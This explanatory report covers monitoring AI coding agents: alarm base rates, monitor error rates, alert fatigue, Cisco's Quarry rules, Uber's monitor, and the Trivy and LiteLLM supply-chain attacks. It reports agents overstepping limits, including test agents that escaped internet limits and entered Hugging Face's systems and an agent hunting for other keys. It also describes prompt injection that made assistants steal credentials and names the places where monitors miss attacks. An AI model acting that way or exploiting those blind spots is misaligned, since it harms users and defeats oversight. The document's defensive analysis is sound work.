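If an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alarm, finding the nine harmful actions takes more than 330 hours. Under the blocking rule from the McAfee case, blocking automatically on such an alarm makes sense only if missing a harmful action would do at least 111 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one.

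More generally, if b is the base rate, d the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

For an alarm to have even odds of being correct, there must be as many correct alarms as false ones. In this example, that allows only about nine false alarms per million actions, less than a hundredth of what the monitor raises. Catching all ten harmful actions would raise the share of correct alarms only to 1%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to about 8%.

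Real monitors may wrongly flag more than 0.1% of actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in the company's coding agent that uses an AI model to approve or block actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few harmful examples, the true miss rate could easily be between 9% and 30%.

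This monitor runs a quick check on every action, then a slower check on only the flagged ones. The quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower check removed most of these false alarms but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't necessarily authorize an agent to delete its history.

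At a rate of 0.4%, a million harmless actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms. That would overwhelm a team of analysts, but in auto mode most of these alarms never reach a person. When an action is refused, Claude Code tries something else. It stops to ask the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Many more false alarms are therefore tolerable if each one makes the agent retry instead of taking up an analyst's time.

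Error rates measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test that used deliberately varied requests for maintenance work, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the test covered only 253 actions and another AI model did much of the labeling. Vague requests are common in real work, though, and they make it hardest for a monitor to identify what the user wanted.

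Security vendors cope with low base rates by filtering in layers. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes two weeks in which the company's systems reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, or about one for every 145 million events. The systems used simple rules, machine-learning models, and steps that merged related alerts and suppressed others. Merging would help with agents too, since an analyst would have only one question to answer about the repeated blocks in the Codex case. But a layer that removes false alarms can also remove real attacks, and the final number of alerts doesn't show how many attacks it removed.

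Most alerts can be false even after filtering. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations center where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

### Alert fatigue

In the agent example above, more than 99% of the alarms are false. People who see too many false alarms stop paying attention to alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false.

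Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on fatigue from coding agents' permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

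Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because their own files were not at risk. That lack of risk is less likely to explain the decline over a session, because it was the same throughout. Real users also approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands.

Fatigue also leads people to turn protections off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, a practice that triggered many of the alerts Fishbein classed as risks. Prompting users too often can therefore leave a computer less safe than prompting them less often.

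Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who take shortcuts, such as suppressing whole groups of alerts or looking only at those with a high severity score, so attackers can go unnoticed among the alerts they skip. SANS, a security training organization, reports that in its 2025 survey two-thirds of security teams could not keep up with their alerts and nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated.

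### Exempting known agents

The simplest remedy is to exempt anything a known coding agent starts from a detection rule. This would prevent many false alarms, but it would also hide attacks on the agent itself. *AI Security 2026* describes a group of at least 19 malicious software packages with names resembling those of genuine developer tools. The packages used prompt injection to make legitimate AI assistants collect keys and passwords and send them to the attacker, and a rule that exempted those assistants would have missed the theft.

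Attackers also use coding agents. In May 2026, Sophos found an intruder inside a customer's network who was running about a dozen agents through Cursor to write malware and test it against security products. A rule exempting all Cursor activity from alerts might have hidden some of this work.

The Hacker News suggests tying exemptions to the agent's process, its working folder, or the reputation of the site it downloads from. A company could require all three, which would have let Codex download Python from the official site into its working folder without raising an alarm. The same download from an unknown site would still raise one. This is much safer than a blanket exemption, but it fails if an attacker puts something harmful on a reputable site.

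A publisher's digital signature has a similar weakness. Fishbein relied partly on signatures to confirm that the Claude installer was genuine. But in 2023, attackers hid malware in a genuine, signed update to the 3CX phone app, and some customers mistook the resulting alerts for false alarms. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 3CX breach to warn against letting AI close alerts on weak evidence.

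Even a full investigation may not settle what an agent was doing. Elastic examined a Mac on which Claude Code had run commands that logged in to a web application through a free tunneling service, which makes a program on one computer reachable from the internet. The commands also retrieved spending figures, opened a second tunnel, and set up programs to keep the connection alive after a restart. An intruder might do all of this to keep access to the machine, or a developer might do it to check a private dashboard from home. One script printed the Russian word for "check," which could point to a foreign attacker or to a developer who speaks Russian.

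Elastic concluded that the evidence supported both readings. It advises analysts not to close such alerts just because a known agent started the activity, and to treat the agent's routine commands as background until something serious happens, such as access to passwords or a new tunnel. That approach seems right, since exempting routine commands is less risky than exempting tunnels.

### Strict credential rules and isolation

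Sophos and The Hacker News both favor relaxing some rules and keeping others, with the strictest rules for passwords and keys. The Hacker News argues that an agent should not get free access to every stored password just because it runs under a trusted employee's account. This is sensible because a stolen password can be used to do damage long after the session ends. But this approach leaves the largest source of alarms in place. Even if Sophos had eliminated every execution block in its June data, more than 70% of the hits would have remained.

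A strict rule can also push an agent toward places that nobody is watching. Anthropic describes an agent that ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. If a rule blocks access to the browser's passwords, an agent may look for a key in an old script instead. A company would do better to remove the agent's reason to search, for example by giving it a separate browser profile with test accounts or a key that works only for the task. The strict rule would then raise fewer false alarms, and the remaining alerts would be more worth investigating.

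Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, which limits the files and passwords they can reach and separates their activity from the employee's. Before coding agents, a strange command that the employee knew nothing about usually suggested an intruder. Now an analyst first has to find out whether an agent ran it.

However, isolation takes work. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability, and that tasks needing the network or the main computer break the isolation. Isolation can also hide an agent's commands from the company's EDR sensor, as in Corde's virtual machine example, so the company would need a second sensor inside the virtual machine or a record from the agent. It also does little to prevent harm through access the agent legitimately has. For example, an agent with permission to change a customer database can still delete records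 from inside a container.

### Letting software close the alerts

Automated triage keeps the rules unchanged and uses software to investigate the alerts they produce. Of the AI-related alerts in Fishbein's study, Intezer's software closed 81.7% without showing them to anyone, sent 5.4%, or about 3,900, to an analyst, and flagged the rest for follow-up. If each alert would have taken an analyst 20 minutes, closing nearly 60,000 saved about 20,000 hours.

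The software classified only 79.8% of the alerts as benign, though, so it must have closed at least 1,400 or so (1.9% of the total) that it had classified as suspicious or malicious. There may have been good reasons, such as a customer's standing instructions, but Fishbein doesn't explain the difference.

Accuracy figures are not much help in judging these decisions. The Hacker News (2026) gives Intezer's verdict accuracy as 98%, based on a different set of 25 million alerts. If 0.02% of alerts are real attacks, software that called every alert harmless would be right 99.98% of the time. At 98% accuracy, 73,000 alerts would produce about 1,460 wrong verdicts, roughly 100 times the number of real attacks that Fishbein found. A buyer needs to know how many alerts about real attacks the software closed by mistake.

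Intezer has argued that closing alerts too easily is dangerous. *Ignored low-priority alerts fuel real enterprise breaches* (Williams, 2026) reports the company's finding that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents, and almost 2% of those on endpoints, began with alerts that security tools had rated low-severity or informational. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* adds that more than 1.6% of its live scans found malware still running on computers where the EDR product had reported the threat as resolved. These figures support Intezer's case for investigating every alert, but they also give customers reason to be wary of any automatic verdict, including Intezer's. If software wrongly closes an alert and nobody looks at it again, neither the software nor the rule that raised the alert gets corrected.

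AI models have some weaknesses of their own when screening alerts. Sophos points out that most AI assistants for analysts don't remember earlier sessions, so they don't know that the same alert turned out to be harmless yesterday. It also cites research in which models given too long to reason changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small number had evidence from working security centers.

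A company can check its triage software by having analysts review a random sample of the alerts the software closed. If they find nothing harmful among 300, the share of closed alerts that were harmful is very likely below 1%. But 1% of the alerts that Intezer's software closed would be nearly 600. To be similarly confident that fewer than 15 were harmful, analysts would have to review about 11,000 without finding a harmful one. Starting with the alerts that the software closed without classifying them as benign would take less work, but it would miss attacks that the software had wrongly classified as benign.

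## Cisco's Quarry and rules for AI agent sessions

Most of the endpoint rules that coding agents triggered in 2026 were written before such agents were common, and they had no access to the request behind an action. At the end of October, the network equipment company Cisco released Project Quarry, a free tool with rules written for agent sessions. Townsend (2026), in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, described it as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across a sequence of individually harmless actions. A Quarry rule is a fixed pattern, like an antivirus signature, but it describes what an agent does instead of what a file contains.

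### How a rule reads a session trace

One of Quarry's examples concerns stolen passwords and keys. Agents often need to read a credentials file or send a request to an outside server in ordinary work. According to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, Quarry raises an alert if the outside request comes within four steps of the read.

Quarry turns each rule into a finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states and may change state with each event it reads. The credentials rule would work roughly like this:

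1. The rule starts in a waiting state and ignores everything except the reading of a credentials file.
2. When the trace records such a read, the rule changes state and starts counting steps.
3. If the agent contacts an outside server within the next four steps, the rule raises an alert.
4. If four steps pass without such a request, the rule goes back to waiting.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a website won't update. The agent reads the error log, opens a settings file that contains a database password, runs a test, and sends a request to a server outside the company. The rule starts counting when the agent opens the settings file and raises an alert two steps later. Quarry also returns the steps and text that triggered the alert, so an analyst doesn't have to reread the whole session (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*).

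The automaton needs to store only its current state and the count, so it can follow a long session using very few computing resources. Quarry can check saved logs or running agents. It does not block actions itself, but other security products can use its results to warn someone or stop the action.

Generic decryption caught polymorphic viruses because a virus had to decrypt itself to run. Similarly, Quarry's credentials rule relies on the fact that an agent can't steal a password without reading it and sending it somewhere, however the prompt injection is worded. But clean programs almost never contained a known virus body, while agents doing legitimate work often read a key and then contact an outside server to log in to a cloud service. A company could exempt approved servers, which would prevent many false alarms but also hide any theft that went through one of them.

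The four-step limit is a compromise, like the limit on how long an antivirus product emulated a file. A longer window would catch slower thefts but also flag more harmless work. The rule also can't match anything the trace doesn't record.

### What Quarry takes from Snort and YARA

Goodtech traces Quarry's approach to three older rule languages: Snort for network traffic, YARA for files, and Sigma for event logs. *GenTI* (2026), a paper on using language models to write detection rules, describes how the first two work. A Snort rule has a header, a message, the content to look for, and some background information. Programs that use such rules can check several million network packets a second. A YARA rule has a name, a description of the threat, a list of strings, and a condition that specifies which combination of strings counts as a match. The condition might require two of three strings,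 so that one common string doesn't raise an alarm on its own.

These languages let a defender who has seen an attack publish a rule that others can read, test and run. Cisco hopes security teams will share rules for agents in the same way. It released Quarry under a license that allows commercial use, together with sample rules, a command-line scanner and a plugin for coding assistants. Its commercial product, Cisco AI Defense, already uses Quarry.

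Quarry checks every rule when it loads and won't start if one contains an error. This is sensible, but a valid rule can still flag half of a company's ordinary work. A validator can also miss faults, as CrowdStrike's did when it passed the faulty update of July 2024. Quarry's developers recommend that people review any AI-written rule before letting the rule block anything.

A second open format, Agent Threat Rules, may compete with Quarry. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* reports that four organizations have adopted it, including Cisco itself and Gen Digital, the parent of Norton and Avast. A Microsoft toolkit copies new rules automatically every week. The rules cover 78 of the 85 attack techniques in one catalog, but that figure only counts techniques that have a rule and is weak evidence of how many real attacks the rules would catch.

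### Where a model's judgment enters

Some conditions, such as a web page containing instructions aimed at an agent, are too varied for a fixed list of phrases to identify every case. A Quarry rule can therefore use a classifier or a language model to detect suspicious text, while ordinary code checks the commands, exact strings and order of events. A single rule can also use a vision model to look for instructions hidden in an image and then check which tools the agent used.

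Requiring both kinds of evidence reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Suppose a sequence rule catches 90% of thefts and flags 1% of harmless sessions, while a classifier catches 90% and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, requiring both to flag a session will catch 81% of thefts and flag 0.02% of harmless sessions. In 10,000 harmless sessions, the combined rule will raise about two false alarms, compared with about 100 for the sequence rule alone, but it will miss 19% of thefts instead of 10%.

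Antipov gives no measured error rates for Quarry and says Cisco had not yet tried it on the real logs of the year's best-known agent incident. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test got around limits on their internet access, found exposed credentials, and spent about two and a half days inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which looked like ordinary operations.

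Cisco used the published timeline to work out where Quarry could have detected the attack. This is weak evidence, because writing a rule for an attack is much easier when its steps are already known. The timeline also contains none of the harmless sessions that the same rules might have flagged.

### Scanning add-ons before agents use them

A company can also check skills, plugins and other add-ons before an agent uses them, which is the closest equivalent of a traditional antivirus scan. Cisco offers free scanners for skills and for tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

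*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a scanner whose first stage uses existing rules for ordinary malicious code. The researchers collected 115,209 rules and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable ones. Because these rules weren't designed for skills, the scanner treats a match only as evidence. An AI model then gives a verdict based on the matches and what the skill does when it runs. The later stages matter because a skill may consist mostly of plain English instructions, where a rule for malicious code has little to match.

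Scanners that use AI models can be very accurate on test data. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 skills in public marketplaces, and used it to test one scanner with several models. The best models caught nearly all the malicious skills and scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed detections and false alarms. The false alarm rate differed considerably between models, so a vendor that switches to a cheaper model could change how often its product raises false alarms, even if it keeps the same rules.

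A company has to scan each version of an add-on only once, so the check can be slow and fairly expensive. But the company can't tell from a scan what an agent will do with a harmless add-on, or what an add-on will download later.

### What Uber measured

The most detailed public comparison of agent monitors comes from Uber, which built a monitor for its own employees' agents and does not sell it. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that collects users' prompts, the agent's recorded reasoning, and its tool calls. One AI model quickly screens each session and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which can read a tool's source code, look up known attacks, and check company policy. In a test, the monitor caught 67% of harmful tasks with access to the source code and 57% without it, which suggests that a session trace alone is sometimes not enough.

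The test had 302 tasks, 42 of them harmful, and averaged 28.5 tool calls per task. The researchers compared Uber's monitor with three others. LlamaFirewall is a guardrail from Meta. GuardAgent checks an agent's behavior against 47 security policies, and ALRPHFS compares that behavior with 301 known attack patterns and uses a model for unclear cases.

| Monitor | Harmful tasks caught, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 | Cost per task | Average time |
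|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 seconds |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 seconds |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 seconds |

Uber's researchers designed the test around the threats they had built their own monitor to find, so it probably favors their product. The test is also small, with 260 harmless tasks. A monitor that raised no false alarms on those tasks could still have a false alarm rate of about 1% in use, or roughly 100 false alarms a day at Uber, where agents run more than 10,000 sessions daily.

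Of the four, ALRPHFS is the most similar to Quarry because it also combines known patterns with a model's judgment. Its results are not encouraging, but Quarry's error rates could be quite different. ALRPHFS looks for behavior whose description resembles a known attack, while Quarry can require exact steps in a particular order.

The LlamaFirewall guardrail did far better on AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, where it caught 37 of 38 attacks but also flagged 21 of 55 harmless tasks. A guardrail looks for suspicious text, which a prompt injection has to contain. It is less useful when the text looks normal and the harm comes from what a tool does. Guardrails and other defenses also tend to perform worse when attackers can study them and adapt, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

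In everyday use, Uber's analysts judged 34% of the monitor's alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were suspicious but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. That is a good result for such rare events, but the false alarms may still cause alert fatigue. Many of them came from long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analyzing a large codebase.

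### How quickly a monitor can respond

A guardrail can check text before the agent acts on it, but the user has to wait for each check. Uber's sensor avoids that delay by collecting data in the background once an hour. It found hundreds of passwords and keys that employees had accidentally shared outside the company, but often too late to prevent the exposure.

Uber therefore added a hook to Cursor and Claude Code that searches each prompt for credentials before sending it to the model. The hook uses fixed patterns and a measure of how random a string looks, without any AI model. Of the 212 strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials. The other six were false alarms, a low number for hundreds of thousands of sessions. These figures don't show how many credentials the hook missed. Li and colleagues concluded that simple checks work well for known patterns like these, but fail when a monitor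 has to understand what a tool does or why the agent is using it.

Delays do more harm when an attack is fast. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which AI helped attackers do about two weeks of human work in less than ten hours. An analyst who reviewed the alert the next morning could have been too late. Session rules such as Quarry's are fast enough to run before each action, so they could hold a suspicious request while a slower model or a person looks at it.

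### Reading every session or only a sample

Checking 10,000 sessions a day at 2.4 cents each would cost about $88,000 a year. A large company can afford that, and its analysts' time may cost more than the models.

When Uber's researchers removed the quick first check and sent every task to the second model, the monitor caught about 80% of harmful tasks instead of 67%. The cost rose to 3.1 cents a task, which would add only $70 a day at 10,000 sessions a day. But false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks rose from zero to two. At that rate, 10,000 harmless sessions a day would produce about 77 false alarms, and dismissing them at 20 minutes each would take nearly 26 hours. The increase could easily be luck, though, so a company should compare false alarms with and without the quick check on its own sessions before deciding whether to keep it.

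The experiment also suggests that the quick check cleared some attacks. A company can look for such mistakes by having the second model read a random sample of the cleared sessions. In Uber's test, the quick check settled 41% of tasks by itself. At that rate, a company with 10,000 daily sessions would have 4,100 cleared ones, and reading a 1% sample of 41 sessions would cost little more than a dollar.

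This sample would reveal common problems faster than rare ones. If one cleared session in 1,000 were harmful and the second model caught 80% of the harmful sessions it read, it would find one about every 30 days. Sampling would be a poor way to stop any particular theft, since 99% of the cleared sessions would go unread. A company could reasonably have the second model read every session in which an agent can move money or reach customer records, and only a sample of the rest.

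### Who tests commercial monitors

The best public data on error rates comes from companies that built monitors for their own use. Uber has published such figures, and so has Anthropic, for auto mode in its coding agent. A buyer can't use either company's results to judge how well a commercial product works.

Academic studies also rarely report how much legitimate activity a defense flagged, although they consistently report how many attacks it stopped, according to the survey of agent security. Buyers need both figures because, as the survey points out, a defense that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of harmless behavior.

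Two independent laboratories have started to fill the gap, but mainly for guardrails. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* sets out 32 scenarios that test how products filter a model's input text, output text, and retrieved documents. According to its *RSA Conference 2026* page, SecureIQLab pays for the tests itself and was considering products from 18 vendors. AMTSO, the antivirus industry's testing standards body, listed the test in its *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), with an April 2026 start and publication scheduled for July 20.

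The plan includes eight false alarm scenarios. SecureIQLab may run many requests in each, but with only one request per scenario, a product that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless requests would have a 43% chance of passing all eight. Antivirus laboratories use far more clean samples. More importantly, the test doesn't cover whole sessions, so even a perfect score would not show that a product could detect a harmful sequence of steps that each look harmless.

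NSS Labs (2026) announced its own test method for AI protection systems on April 28. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the company had published a white paper on testing guardrails a month earlier, with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. In the paper, NSS Labs argued that many companies' AI systems fail basic guardrail tests. This may well be true, but the companies that supported the paper sell AI or security products and could benefit if customers believed it.

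Until laboratories publish results for session monitors, the most useful evidence will probably come from a trial on the buyer's own sessions. The buyer can set the product to raise alerts without blocking anything and count the false alarms for a few weeks. It can also have its security staff stage attacks, as Uber did, to see what the product misses.

### Monitoring or permissions first

Security specialists disagree about whether monitoring should come first. The RSA Conference, a large security industry event, published an article arguing that companies need to monitor behavior because "valid actions can produce malicious outcomes." On this view, permission checks are not enough, because an agent can drift from the user's request even when each step is allowed.

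Lorica's account of recent incidents supports starting with permissions. Attackers mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as accounts with too much access, internal systems exposed unnecessarily, and configuration mistakes. The agents were unusual mainly in their persistence, because they could try thousands of approaches and lose little when one failed. Removing unnecessary access makes all those attempts less likely to succeed, whether or not a monitor detects them.

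Both sides can use the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. The agents got in with credentials that somebody had left exposed, so better credential control might have stopped them. They then worked inside the company's systems for two and a half days, long enough for even a slow monitor to have raised an alarm.

The case for limiting permissions first is stronger. Suppose 1,000 agents can read a customer database but only 50 need to. If every agent is equally likely to cause a leak, removing access from the other 950 prevents 95% of leaks and raises no false alarms. Uber's monitor caught two-thirds of harmful tasks in its test. A monitor that caught the same share of leaks would miss a third, and it might catch some of the others only after the data had gone. Using both measures would let through fewer than 2% of the original leaks.

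Monitors may also be weakest where permissions are too broad. Uber's monitor caught all five test attacks that tried to get around security controls, but only one of five that abused permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference makes sense because an agent misusing its legitimate access can look much like one doing its job.

Permissions are hard to set well, however. A company can't easily predict every file an agent will need, and an employee whose agent keeps failing may give it access to everything. The company can use session records to see which permissions its agents used over a month, remove the rest, and restore any that turn out to be necessary.

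Vuksan, who had warned against letting AI close alerts on weak evidence, discusses a new agent safety platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026). He thinks the platform enforces limits in the right place but still needs information about what those limits let through, because nearly all of the year's agent incidents involved the software supply chain, the outside code that programs depend on.

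## The Trivy and LiteLLM compromises of March 2026

In March 2026, attackers put password-stealing malware into official releases of Trivy, a free security scanner, and LiteLLM, a free AI gateway. They took over the means of publishing updates, so customers installed the malware themselves, whereas the Witty worm had exploited a flaw in a security product's code. The European Commission and Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading AI developers, confirmed breaches.

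### The keys and records that these tools can reach

Software companies usually test and publish their code with a build system, a set of servers that runs a list of jobs whenever a programmer changes the code. One of those jobs may run Trivy, which checks the code and its components for known security flaws. Other jobs need passwords to publish the finished program or change the company's cloud servers. Trivy doesn't need these passwords to scan code, but it can read them if all the jobs share one environment. An attacker who controls Trivy can collect passwords from every company that runs it this way.

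LiteLLM gives a company one connection to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, with budgets and logging. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that LiteLLM therefore stores the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. Anyone who steals them can run models at the company's expense. LiteLLM was also widely used, with Trend Micro counting about 3.4 million downloads in one day.

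A gateway's records can be as sensitive as its keys. LiteLLM advertises logs for every request and a tool for tracing large groups of agents, and says it keeps credentials, spending and audit data tied to whoever made each request. SafeDep, the security company that published *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), sells an agent monitor that it says audits every action a customer's agents take.

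The damage from a breach depends partly on how long the monitor keeps these traces. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, and one session in 1,000 contains a working password. A monitor that keeps traces for 90 days holds about 900 passwords, compared with about 70 if it keeps them for a week. But with only a week of traces, an investigator who learns of an intrusion a month later can't find out how it began.

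### How attackers got into Trivy

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, dates the first intrusion to late February. Attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and took a powerful access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4.

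They also altered two add-ons that run Trivy inside GitHub's build system. Users typically choose an add-on's version by its tag, a label that the project can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the main add-on's 77 tags to malicious code, so even users who had deliberately stayed on an old version received the malware. It ran before the real scan, which then finished normally, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

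Aqua found the attack after about three hours, though the main add-on remained dangerous for about 12. The attackers had regained access, and on March 22 they published two more malicious versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, as Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that Docker and Aqua removed the images the next morning.

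Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products. It builds them on separate systems and deliberately adopts new Trivy code late, after a security review.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software, at 10:39 UTC on March 24. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware in these releases looked for, including cloud keys, database passwords and secrets in the computer's settings. In the second version, the malware ran whenever Python started, even to run an unrelated program.

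A bug in the malware led to its discovery. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malware kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research agents. A plugin in the coding tool Cursor had automatically installed LiteLLM on that computer. Better-written malware would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

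LiteLLM said the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 1 hour 19 minutes until the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes until PyPI quarantined the package. PyPI's timing is probably more reliable, since PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine.

The download counts differ for the same reason. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a count of 46,996 over 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the longer period. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because a build system may download the same package many times a day.

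Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, attributed its compromise to Trivy in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). They wrote that LiteLLM's build system had installed Trivy without specifying a version, in an environment where the scanner could read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) and PyPI both present the link between the two compromises as fact.

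The link is plausible, but nobody has publicly proved how the attackers got the passwords. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined LiteLLM's build logs and found the clean version of Trivy, 0.69.3, in every run it sampled between March 19 and 24. The malicious version may have run in a build that BoostSecurity didn't sample, or the attackers may have got the passwords some other way.

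There is better evidence that the same group attacked both projects. Datadog Security Labs places both attacks in one campaign, which had also reached the security company Checkmarx. The Trivy malware contained the name of a known group, TeamPCP. Aqua acknowledged that the name could be a false lead but thought the methods fit the group. Australian police later charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP.

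### Confirmed victims

The European Commission is the best-documented victim. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reported that attackers stole a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on March 19 and used it the same day to look for more secrets. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later. By then, the attackers were copying data from the system behind many of the EU's public websites.

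The attackers took 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data related to as many as 71 clients of the web hosting service, at least 29 of them EU bodies outside the Commission. Another criminal group published the data on March 28.

CERT-EU had "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy, and the circumstantial evidence is strong. The Commission had been running a malicious version, the theft happened on the day of the Trivy attack, and the attackers took the kind of key that the malware collected.

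Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected through LiteLLM, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) mentioned what it described as unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) also lists Sportradar, a Swiss sports technology company, as a victim, citing a report by the security firm VECERT. The stolen records reportedly covered about 26,000 users and named 161 client organizations.

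Estimates of the total are much larger. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, knew of more than 1,000 affected online business systems by early April. In August, SC Media reported that the security company CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organizations and more than 430,000 build pipelines had been exposed. CloudSEK's figures came from a reconstruction, and the company said they needed independent verification. Some exposed organizations may not have lost any data, but many that did have probably never announced it.

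### A second attack on LiteLLM in October

After the March compromise, LiteLLM planned to separate its build jobs, sign its releases, and replace permanent publishing passwords with temporary ones. It soon started doing the last two, using PyPI's system for temporary passwords. Attackers still published a malicious version on October 21.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when somebody at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The company removed the file and recognized that it had to revoke the key, but never did. The system also held a GitHub token so that the agents could submit code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave access to all the company's code.

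On October 10, an attacker used the old key to get the owner's token, then stole tokens from two engineers. Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. But that week, LiteLLM had let any two engineers approve a release to send out bug fixes faster. The attacker requested the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway, though more conspicuously.

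| | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How they reached PyPI | Direct upload, bypassing the usual release process | LiteLLM's official release process |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious |

The October malware also took AI providers' keys from the gateway's own database. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was reportedly trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could run (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). By October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

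LiteLLM has also had serious flaws of its own. DepScope's *litellm* lists one from 2025 that leaked keys for Langfuse, a service that records what AI applications send and receive. Version 1.84.0 fixed another that let outsiders get past the gateway's login check. In *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported more flaws on October 14 and told users to patch immediately. A week later, the newest version was malicious. These problems all concern one popular product, so they don't show how common such flaws are among agent monitors.

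### Fixed versions and waiting periods

A customer can pin a package, or install only a chosen version until someone changes it. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected by the March attack because it used pinned components. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version each time.

Pinning by version number would not have protected users of Trivy's add-ons, because the attackers had moved the version labels to malicious code. Aqua recommends pinning to a fingerprint of the exact code instead. A company's pins also don't protect people who install the software it publishes. According to Willison, 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

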